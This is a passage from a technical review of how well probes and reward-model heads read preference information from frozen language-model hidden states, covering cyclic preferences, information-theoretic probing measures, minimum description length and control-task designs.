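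Zhang and colleagues tested their general preference model on four sets of artificial cycles made from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings on several criteria. They created the cycles by switching criteria between pairs, for example ranking one pair on honesty and another on helpfulness. Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%, below the two-thirds limit for cycles of three, while the general preference model scored 100% on all four sets. This confirms that the model can fit cycles, but it isn't evidence that people have cyclic preferences. The test pairs also came from the same dataset used for training.

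The new model also did better on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. With Gemma-2B-it as the base, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to as much as 82.3%, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.6% to 91.9%. RewardBench consists largely of separate pairs, which ordinary scores can in principle rank perfectly, so the gain probably comes from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the request-dependent weights or an effect of the longer vectors on training.

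Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they used these models to train a chatbot. After three rounds of one training method with the 2B preference models, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4-turbo was 45.6% with the general model and 42.1% with Bradley–Terry. The general model had led the chatbot to write longer replies, and after a correction for reply length, the win rates were 36.1% with the general model and 40.0% with Bradley–Terry.

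Allowing cycles can make simpler patterns harder to represent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, consider a reply D that beats every member of a cycle. A single plane can't represent this, because D beats only the replies whose vectors lie within 180 degrees of its own on one side. Replies confined to that half-circle have a clear order, so they can't form a cycle. Additional planes can represent some of these cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of planes is enough for every cycle.

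Their solution adds an ordinary score to the cyclic one, giving r(A) − r(B) + s(A, B). With vectors of length 1 and equally weighted planes, the cyclic part never exceeds 1, so D always wins if its ordinary score is more than 1 point higher. The combined model improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.23 points with Gemma-2B-it. Huang and colleagues train the language model together with its new heads, so the result doesn't show how much a similar reader would recover from a frozen model.

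### How often people's preferences form cycles

Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether people's preferences are ever truly cyclic. Inconsistent choices are common, but many have simpler explanations. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place on campus and teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over the three days, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. These combined choices form a cycle, even though her ranking is transitive every day.

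In a mixture of transitive rankings, P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) still can't exceed 1, where P(x, y) is the share of choices of x over y. The adviser's total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which meets this condition. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the condition on data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, including some that used choices designed to produce cycles. They found violations no more often than chance would explain.

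Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, reach a different conclusion by also using response times. People tend to decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is when random errors are most likely. A cycle of fast decisions is therefore harder to dismiss as noise. In two experiments with repeated choices between lotteries, participants' majority choices violated transitivity in 20.6% and 15.4% of the potential cycles. Every decision was fast in 54% of these violations in the first experiment and 90% in the second.

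One participant usually chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, and the $425 lottery over a 35% chance of $450, but chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one. A stricter test, based on the full distribution of response times, confirmed all three preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that in such cycles, people typically accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the total change when they face it at once. This is good evidence that cyclic preferences exist, but choices between lotteries with such similar odds and payoffs are weak evidence of how common those preferences are among chatbot replies.

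Other kinds of judgment produce fewer cycles. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of the sets of three comparisons between people's motives were intransitive. The rate was 2.6% when the same participants compared ages, heights and weights, where any violation must be a mistake. A similar study, *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, found an average rate of 4%.

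There is much less evidence about intransitive preferences between replies from language models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists near ties, subjective tasks and disagreements between groups of annotators as common sources of cycles, and keeps the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), removing cycles from AI evaluators' preferences improved results on several tasks, which suggests that most of those cycles were noise, though this may not hold for human preferences.

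Pooling labels from many people can create cycles even if each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions about how rankings vary, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. Scoring replies separately for each annotator group would remove the cycle in this example, but preference datasets often pool the labels.

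Cycles probably still reduce a linear probe's accuracy only slightly. If annotators compared all three pairs among three replies to each request, and 8% of these sets were cyclic, a perfect one-score reader would get one of the three pairs wrong in each cyclic set and could reach 97.3% accuracy on the majority choices. Cycles at that rate would account for few of the errors of a probe that is right about 60% of the time.

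## Does a more accurate head show that the model encodes more?

On identical inputs, Kirin's per-reply network beats a linear probe by 2.3 points. Ouro's hidden states may hold preference information in a form that only a nonlinear reader can use. Or the network may have learned something about preference that Ouro had not, and used the hidden states merely as a copy of the text. Accuracy on new pairs can't separate these explanations, because either one would raise it. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if a representation loses nothing about its input, a flexible enough reader with enough training data can learn any task from it.

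### Hidden states hold no more than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this observation into a theorem. They measure what a representation X reveals about a label Y by mutual information,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about the label, which is one bit when both replies are equally likely to be preferred. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor given X. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y, so I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X) for every function f.

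Hidden states h are a function of the text, so the inequality applies to them. Suppose also that different texts always produce different states. Some function g then recovers the text from h, and applying the inequality twice gives

I(Y; text) ≥ I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; g(h)) = I(Y; text).

The two ends are equal, so the middle equals them too. The states therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, for any label and any model.

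Pimentel and colleagues defend the uniqueness assumption by pointing out that sentences are countable and real-valued vectors are not, so two sentences are very unlikely to have exactly the same vector. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but this isn't an obvious obstacle for a preference reader. A pooled vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits, while 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most about 4,700. The vector therefore has room for the whole reply, although recovering the reply from an average might be hopeless in practice.

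Pimentel and colleagues argue against the usual preference for simple probes. Subtracting a reader's average loss in bits from H(Y), the entropy of the labels, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the states and the labels, and the bound gets tighter as the reader improves. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate reader they can train, and learning the task is no different from finding the information in the states. But they accept that a perfect reader would measure how far the text determines the label, which is a fact about language or people rather than about the model.

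An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows that trained probes can fall well short of extracting all the available information. They trained deep nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using states from the language model BERT or vectors from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT's states can't be less informative than fastText's vectors, but the probes did better with BERT in only five languages. In Basque, an initial uncertainty of 3.17 fell to 0.36 with BERT and to 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data. The score of a trained probe or head evidently depends on how hard the information is to extract, which mutual information doesn't take into account.

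A language model's embedding layer is a table that assigns each token a vector regardless of context, so it contains no computation about the reply as a whole. Even so, a head with dozens of transformer layers on top of it could become very accurate if trained on enough preference pairs. That head would be a reward model trained from scratch, apart from its token vectors, and its accuracy would not show what the frozen model's upper layers encode. Heads range continuously from a linear probe to this extreme, and there is no obvious point where a head stops reading what the model has computed and starts computing preference itself.

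### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

Linear probes can also learn on their own. A probe without a constant term ranks a pair correctly when the dot product of its weights and the pair's difference vector has the right sign. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible labelings of n pairs such a probe with d weights can reproduce. Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation of this count in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

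Suppose we add one pair to n existing pairs. Every labeling that the probe could already fit extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some weights that fit it also give the new pair a score of exactly zero, because a tiny change in the weights can then tip that score either way. Requiring a zero score uses up one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) labelings have this property, and

C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

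A single pair can have either label. Starting from there and applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The formula assumes that the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. With two weights, the probe can fit all 4 labelings of two pairs, 6 of the 8 labelings of three pairs, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. If the three pairs compare three replies with one another, the six labelings are the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, which no single score can represent.

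A probe with d weights can fit every labeling of n examples when n ≤ d and exactly half of them when n = 2d. When d is large, the share it can fit drops from nearly all to nearly none as n passes through a narrow range around 2d.

Kirin's probe on all four loops has 8,192 weights, so it could perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, on 1,000 training pairs in general position. Kirin used 32,000 pairs, and the probe could perfectly fit fewer than one in 10^1,700 random labelings of that many.

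A linear probe could still memorize many of the labels. If it has d weights and is fitted to n pairs by least squares with no penalty on the weights, the expected share of random training labels it gets right is roughly Φ(√(d / (n − d))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 8,192 weights and 32,000 pairs, that share is 72%. Rane and colleagues used 2,048 coordinates and 8,000 pairs, which is the same ratio, so even a linear head in their setup should be able to fit about 72% of random labels. Their briefly trained head fitted only 60–61% of the real ones.

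Real hidden states often vary mainly along a few directions, and weight penalties restrict a probe further, so these figures overstate how much it would memorize in practice. Memorized labels don't help on new pairs unless the same texts recur, so Cover's result isn't a reason to doubt held-out accuracy. It does show that a probe can memorize labels even if it only computes a weighted sum.

### What a sparse head gains

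Limiting what a linear head can memorize may make it more accurate. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) trained linear heads on frozen states of Llama-3.2-1B, which have 2,048 coordinates. The training included a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

Their theory explains why this could help. If preference depends on all d coordinates, the smallest achievable error in the estimated scores is proportional to d/n. If it depends on only k of them, the error can fall to the order of k log(d/k)/n. In the experiment with 800 pairs from the rm-static dataset, the head kept about 4.5% of its weights, or about 92. Without constants, the two expressions are then 2.56 and 0.36. Only their ratio is meaningful, but it suggests that when most coordinates don't matter, a probe or head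 trained to use only a few could learn from far fewer labels.

Yao and colleagues report that the penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%, and that the penalized head was more accurate at every number of training pairs they tried. Both heads read the same states, so the gain can't come from what the model encodes. It is comparable to the 2.3-point difference between Kirin's linear and nonlinear readers. Anyone who compares a carefully penalized head with an unpenalized one could easily mistake better estimation for states that encode more.

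The baseline was weak, though. With 800 pairs and no penalty, a head with 2,048 weights can fit any set of labels, and with 3,200 pairs it can still fit almost any set. A penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks them without setting them to zero, might have produced much of the same gain.

The surviving weights don't identify a fixed set of preference coordinates either. With 3,200 pairs, the head kept 7.5% of its weights, or about 154, partly because Yao and colleagues halved the penalty when the number of pairs quadrupled. This kind of penalty also tends to keep one of several correlated coordinates and drop the others, so a sparse head is consistent with the SparseRM evidence that the information is spread widely.

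### For and against simple probes

Researchers who prefer linear probes usually argue that these probes measure accessible information. Alain and Bengio originally reasoned that an image classifier's last layer feeds a linear output step, so training pushes its states toward a form in which a weighted sum can separate the classes. This argument is weaker for preference because a language model's output step predicts tokens, and training it to do so doesn't require a separate direction for what people like. At lower layers, the states feed further nonlinear computation, so they don't have to represent preference linearly for the model to use it.

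A linear probe can miss information that the model has already computed. Suppose two coordinates, x and y, place every good reply on a circle of radius 2 and every poor reply on a circle of radius 1, both centered at the origin, with random angles. Given one good and one poor reply, any linear probe ranks them correctly only half the time, because the good reply is as likely to lie on one side of the origin as on the other. A head that computes x² + y² ranks every pair correctly.

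In that example, the model distinguishes good replies from poor ones and the head only reads off the distance. In the earlier example of requests for detail or brevity, the layer represents the request and the reply separately, and the head has to combine them. In both cases the linear probe scores 50% and the nonlinear head scores 100%. Restricting the head's form can't show whether the head reads the distinction from the layer or computes it here, because both tasks need much the same arithmetic.

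Curved encodings do occur in real models. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that BERT often represents a word's position in the sentence along a spiral. They also show the problem with pursuing simplicity for its own sake. When they severely limited the size of a linear probe's weights, the best input for predicting parts of speech was a one-hot encoding, which gives each word its own coordinate and ignores context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, this encoding and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity.

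This is because a word's identity almost determines its part of speech. Looking up each word's label in the training data gives 86% accuracy in English. A tightly restricted probe can use little beyond the strongest surface cue, so it does best on whichever input makes that cue easiest to find. Some preference benchmarks have a similar shortcut. On RewardBench 2, a classifier using only reply lengths is right 96% of the time, so a search for the simplest accurate classifier would lead to one that uses length and not the hidden states.

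### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition of information. Let V be a family of allowed readers, such as all linear probes on 2,048 coordinates. Each reader f assigns a probability f[x](y) to label y after seeing x. The family's remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any member can achieve:

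H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

(Strictly it is the greatest lower bound, since no single reader may attain it.) H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the readers see no input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The family V must include readers whose output does not depend on the input, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

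Computation can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text but is almost useless to a reader who can't break the code. Similarly, a language model's layers can make information usable to a linear probe that couldn't use it in the embeddings.

The preference signal is small when measured in bits. On the same 512 components, Kirin's linear probe is 62.5% accurate and its per-reply network is 64.9% accurate. If the pairs are balanced and each classifier always reports its accuracy as its confidence, the probe provides roughly 0.046 of the one bit in each label and the network provides roughly 0.065. By this estimate, the network extracts about 40% more information from the hidden states, though both extract little.

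A nonlinear head's higher accuracy doesn't show that the model encodes more. Given unlimited data, a family of nonlinear heads that includes every linear head must do at least as well as the linear heads alone. To learn about the model, researchers need to keep the family fixed and change the hidden states it reads, for example by comparing two layers or two models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a representation adds to another variable. With reply length as that variable, it would measure how much the hidden states improve preference prediction beyond length.

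*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses both the average and a version for individual examples, which compares the probability a reader gives the actual label with the probability it would give without the input. If a reader assigns 73% to the person's choice and would assign 50% without the input, the pair contributes 0.55 bits. If it assigns 30% instead of 73%, the pair contributes −0.74 bits. These values could show whether a head's advantage comes from many pairs or from a few unusual ones.

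Xu and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate V-information reliably when the family isn't too complex, but their guarantee is loose for a signal this weak. With 32,000 pairs and predicted probabilities between 37% and 63%, one of its two error terms is about 0.04 bits at 90% confidence, nearly as large as the 0.046 bits estimated for the linear probe. Held-out pairs give a more precise estimate in practice.

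A more basic limitation is that the definition uses the best reader in the family V, regardless of how many labels it takes to find that reader. If V consists of large transformers, the embedding layer again contains as much usable information as any layer above it.

### The cost of learning the labels

Minimum description length takes the number of labels into account. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had a trained reader, sending each label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the reader gives that label. He doesn't, so the total also includes the bits he needs to obtain a reader.

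One way to include that cost is the online code. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a type of reader and a training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any reader, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same reader on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. The total length is

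L = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of the losses, in bits, on each new block.

Suppose Alice has 3,200 preference labels and two readers to choose from, both of which eventually reach 66% accuracy. Each reader's confidence on every pair equals its accuracy, so sending a label takes 0.925 bits at 66% accuracy and 1 bit at 50%. The table shows each reader's accuracy on each new block and the bits needed to send that block's labels.

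| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Fast-learning reader | Slow-learning reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | No reader yet, 200 bits | No reader yet, 200 bits |
| 200 | 200 | 62%, 192 bits | 50%, 200 bits |
| 400 | 400 | 64%, 377 bits | 54%, 398 bits |
| 800 | 800 | 65%, 747 bits | 60%, 777 bits |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 66%, 1,480 bits | 66%, 1,480 bits |
| Total | 3,200 | 2,996 bits | 3,055 bits |

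Sending the labels without a reader would take 3,200 bits, so the fast learner saves 204 bits and the slow learner saves 145. Final accuracy does not reflect this difference. If Bob had the finished reader from the start, the labels would take about 2,959 bits. The fast learner needs nearly 40 bits more than that, and the slow learner nearly 100 more, because they are still learning while the labels are sent.

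Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, an earlier language model. A nonlinear probe on its embedding layer predicted parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and tags assigned to words at random with 96.3%. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Code length therefore suggests that the embeddings encode the real tags better, while accuracy alone would suggest the opposite.

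They also used a variational code, which includes the reader's weights in the code length and removes units that add more length than they save. For parts of speech at ELMo's first contextual layer, it reduced the reader's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

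Voita and Titov conclude that the two codes agree, which is true for most tasks. But for named entities and for relations between words, the variational code is shorter at the first contextual layer and the online code is slightly shorter at the second. Small differences in code length therefore need as much caution as small differences in accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the result depends on the prior, the assumptions about likely weights that Alice and Bob share before they start. Researchers can always choose a prior that makes the head they prefer look simple. The online code has the same problem, because its length doesn't count whatever Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. A large head already trained on other preference pairs would produce a short code even on the embedding layer. A short code therefore shows that the labels are easy to learn with this head from these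 states. As with V-information, comparing models requires using the same head and training procedure for each.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes of varying complexity and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They consider one representation better than another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity, and they summarize the comparison with the area under each frontier.

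Pimentel and colleagues measured a probe's complexity in two ways. One was the size of a linear probe's weights, and the other was how many training labels a probe could still fit after the labels were shuffled. This second measure works for any type of probe. For each representation, they trained 50 networks with zero to five hidden layers. On full grammatical parsing in English, the area under the accuracy-complexity curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, BERT fell slightly behind fastText, at 0.25 against 0.27. BERT's advantage was clearer on parsing than on parts of speech, so they recommend harder tasks, where a simple lookup performs poorly.

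Some of their complexity measures are of little use for preference probes. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent rows it has, and a preference probe has only one row, so its rank is always 1. Memorization is a more informative measure, and the formula for random labels gives a rough estimate of it for Kirin's linear probes, all trained on 32,000 pairs.

| Input to the linear probe | Weights | Random training labels fitted (estimate) | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
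|---|---|---|---|
| 512 components of the last loop | 512 | 55% | 62.5% |
| Full last loop | 2,048 | 60% | 61.5% |
| All four loops | 8,192 | 72% | 60.6% |

The estimates assume no weight penalty, so the real probes would have memorized less. Even so, the smallest probe is the simplest and most accurate, which fits the earlier explanation that the larger ones overfit. The per-reply network is more accurate than all three, but placing it on the plot would require training it on shuffled labels. If it fitted few of them, its lead would be less likely to come from a greater capacity to memorize, although it might still be computing something that Ouro doesn't.

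None of the preference studies discussed so far reports V-information, a description length or an accuracy–complexity curve for its readers. The online code would be easy to add, since it needs only the reader's loss on new pairs as the training set grows. Yang and colleagues came close to doing this when they trained a head on a frozen model with three training set sizes, from 8,000 to 400,000 pairs.

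## Which controls separate reading a representation from learning the task?

Control experiments help separate what the frozen model has computed from what the reader has learned from the labels. Researchers can train the reader on labels that the model can't have represented, or keep the original labels and take the hidden states from an untrained network. They can also check whether something simpler, such as reply length, would give the same accuracy.

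### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for probes that predict each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, using each tag about as often as it occurs in real text.
2. Give every occurrence of a word the same tag, whatever the context. If "cat" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence.
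3. Train a new copy of the probe on the same hidden states with these labels, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with language, so the model can't have represented them. A probe can predict them only by recognizing each word from its hidden state and memorizing that word's tag. This works on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

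The results below are for the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 values | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Nonlinear, 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

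The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags. Its small advantage on real tags could easily come from memorizing words. Shrinking the nonlinear probe from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 12.2 points on random tags, so nearly all of the extra units were unnecessary for the real task.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It raised selectivity for the linear probe but slightly lowered it for the nonlinear part-of-speech probes. This is not very surprising, because dropout is meant to stop a probe from fitting peculiarities of its training sentences, and a memorized word tag works just as well in new sentences. Penalizing large weights or training on fewer sentences did help at some settings.

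The probes also made different errors. The nonlinear probe often labeled singular proper nouns ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company's name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate cues for proper nouns and plurals into a distinction that ELMo itself may not have made.

On a harder task, low selectivity was not enough reason to reject the nonlinear probe. The task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and the control randomly assigned each word a rule to attach to itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. But after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers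 still outperformed the bilinear one, 92.8% to 91.0%. They conclude that a bilinear probe cannot access some of ELMo's information about syntax. Similarly, a preference head could outperform a linear probe because it can access information that the linear probe cannot, even if the head is also better at memorizing.

### Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states

Control accuracy can depend on more than the reader's own ability to memorize, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running control tasks on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a trained prefix, which is a set of artificial token vectors placed before the text so that the frozen model outputs the tag itself.

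| Reader | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Resetting the weights lowered control accuracy by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the nonlinear probe and 67 for the prefix, although none of the readers had changed. The two controls also give conflicting results for the prefix. It has the lowest selectivity of the three on GPT-2, which suggests that it learns a great deal on its own. On the reset copy, however, it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6%). Li and colleagues trust this second result, which suggests that the prefix learns very little.

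Selectivity is still useful, but the objection limits what it can show. A probe must recognize a word to memorize its tag, and some hidden states make this easier than others. When two probes read the same states, a difference in control accuracy still reflects the probes, but when one probe reads two layers or two models, the difference reflects how easily it can identify words from each.

A linear probe on ELMo's second contextual layer is slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe there gets some of its accuracy from word identity rather than from a representation of grammar.

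### Shuffled preference labels test for leakage

A control task that trains readers to predict a coin toss for each preference pair would reveal differences in capacity only on the training pairs, where a larger reader can memorize more of the tosses. Nothing in those pairs helps predict the toss for a new pair, so every reader, from a 41-parameter probe to a large transformer, would score about 50% on held-out pairs. With 8,000 test pairs, 95% of results would fall between 48.9% and 51.1%.

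Selectivity calculated this way is just accuracy minus 50 points. On the same 512 components, Kirin's per-reply network would have a selectivity of 14.9 points and the linear probe 12.5, so the more accurate of the two would automatically look more selective.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, recommends that probing studies report control-task baselines, but it describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Hewitt and Liang's version attaches the random label to something that recurs, as words do in almost any text, whereas a preference pair usually occurs once.

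Shuffled labels are still a useful test for leakage. If a reader predicts them much better than chance on held-out pairs, the evaluation has a flaw, such as the same pair appearing in both the training and test sets. Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy can also raise the reported accuracy above 50%.

However, a result of 50% doesn't rule out every leak. A probe can gain an advantage from texts shared between training and test pairs, but shuffling hides this because no text tends to win once the labels are random.

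Shuffling the labels also can't detect an input that contains the answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a collection of court cases in which a classifier had to predict the outcome from the facts. An early version reached an AUROC of about 0.82. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) But the extracted "facts" included verdicts and awards, and about a fifth of the opinions were written after the case had been decided. Shuffling the labels would have broken the link between those words and the outcome, so the test would not have exposed the leak.

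### Control tasks that a preference reader could learn

A control task that measures capacity needs random labels that carry over to new pairs, so the labels must depend on something that recurs across pairs. This could be the length of a reply, the model that wrote it, or the request. The designs below are untested and based on an analogy with Hewitt and Liang's.

Length is the easiest to use because every reply has one. Divide replies into bands by length, and give each band a random score:

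| Reply length | Random score |
|---|---|
| Under 50 words | 0.7 |
| 50 to 99 words | 0.2 |
| 100 to 199 words | 0.9 |
| 200 words or more | 0.4 |

The reply with the higher score counts as preferred, so a 120-word reply beats a 30-word one, 30 words beats 250, and 250 beats 70. Pairs of replies in the same band are left out. To succeed on new pairs, a reader has to estimate each reply's length from its hidden state and memorize an arbitrary order of bands. More bands would give it more to memorize.

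The control labels should also be about as noisy as the real ones. Under the simple model of rater error used earlier, an HH-RLHF label matches the majority preference 75.5% of the time, so flipping 24.5% of the control labels at random would give both tasks the same accuracy ceiling. Hewitt and Liang similarly matched the frequencies of their random tags to real text.

If the dataset records which model wrote each reply, the control can instead use a random ranking of those models. It has to be a ranking because tossing a separate coin for each pair of models would put a quarter of all sets of three models into a cycle, and no reader that gives each reply one score can fit a cycle. A linear probe would then do badly on the control because of its form, and would look selective for a reason unrelated to memorization.

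A control based on requests has the same problem. Suppose each request has several pairs of replies and a random rule for whether the longer or shorter reply wins. The request cancels out of a linear probe's comparison, as it did in the example of requests for detail and brevity, so the probe would probably stay near 50% accuracy. A nonlinear head could learn some of the rules. The difference in selectivity would mostly reflect the known fact that a nonlinear head can represent interactions between request and reply, while a linear probe can't.

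Suppose Kirin's per-reply network led the linear probe by six points on the length-band control. Its 2.3-point lead on real preferences could then come from a greater ability to memorize surface features. This explanation would be much less likely if the network and the probe tied on the control.

### An adapted control from research on reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show how to adapt control tasks to a new kind of label. They had two language models write out their reasoning before answering questions from 25 tasks. They then inserted the hidden state from each reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled each state by whether the second run gave the right answer, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

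Earlier tokens succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating a token's position. Position is therefore the recurring unit in their controls:

- In the origin control, every position gets one random label, shared by all states at that position. A probe can predict it only by working out where a state came from.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but nothing else about a state predicts its label.

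For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. Position evidently explains only a small part of the result. For both models, the real probe scored higher than the within-position control on all 25 tasks. This includes the one task where Qwen 2.5 7B's probe was almost at chance (0.524), though on that task the probe did not score higher than the origin control.

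A similar control to the within-position one works for preference. It groups pairs by the difference in length between their replies, then shuffles within each group whether the longer reply won. If the longer reply won seven of ten pairs in a group, it still wins seven after the shuffle, though usually a different seven. A reader trained on these labels can learn only how length predicts preference.

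On HH-RLHF, where length predicts little, the control's accuracy would probably be just above 50%. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where a length-only classifier is right 80% of the time, it might approach that figure. If it did, Mukherjee and Sitaram's best probe, which scored 84.6% there, would have a selectivity of only about five points. The probe still might not get most of its accuracy from length, because it could recognize the better answer by other means on pairs where length gives the same choice.

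### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the labels but takes the hidden states from a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* with LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time. They trained nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech and a more detailed set of 1,327 grammatical tags. The table compares the best layer of an untrained LSTM with the best language model and with a rule that gives each word its most common tag.

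| Task | Labeled sentences used | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| Detailed tags | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Detailed tags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Detailed tags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, the untrained network comes within about three points of the language model on parts of speech, but with 1% of the labels it falls 15 points behind and does worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the untrained LSTM still mixing information about neighboring words into each hidden state. Given enough labels, a probe can identify those words and memorize which combinations go with which tag, but with few labels, most combinations in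 the test sentences are new to it. A further experiment supports this explanation, as probes identified neighboring words more accurately from the untrained network's states than from any trained network's.

A preference study could use the same control by training its reader on a randomly initialized copy of the model. The average of the copy's token states still carries information about which words a reply contains, so a reader trained on tens of thousands of pairs might do fairly well. Repeating the comparison with fewer pairs would show whether the trained model makes preference easier to learn, as it did for grammar.

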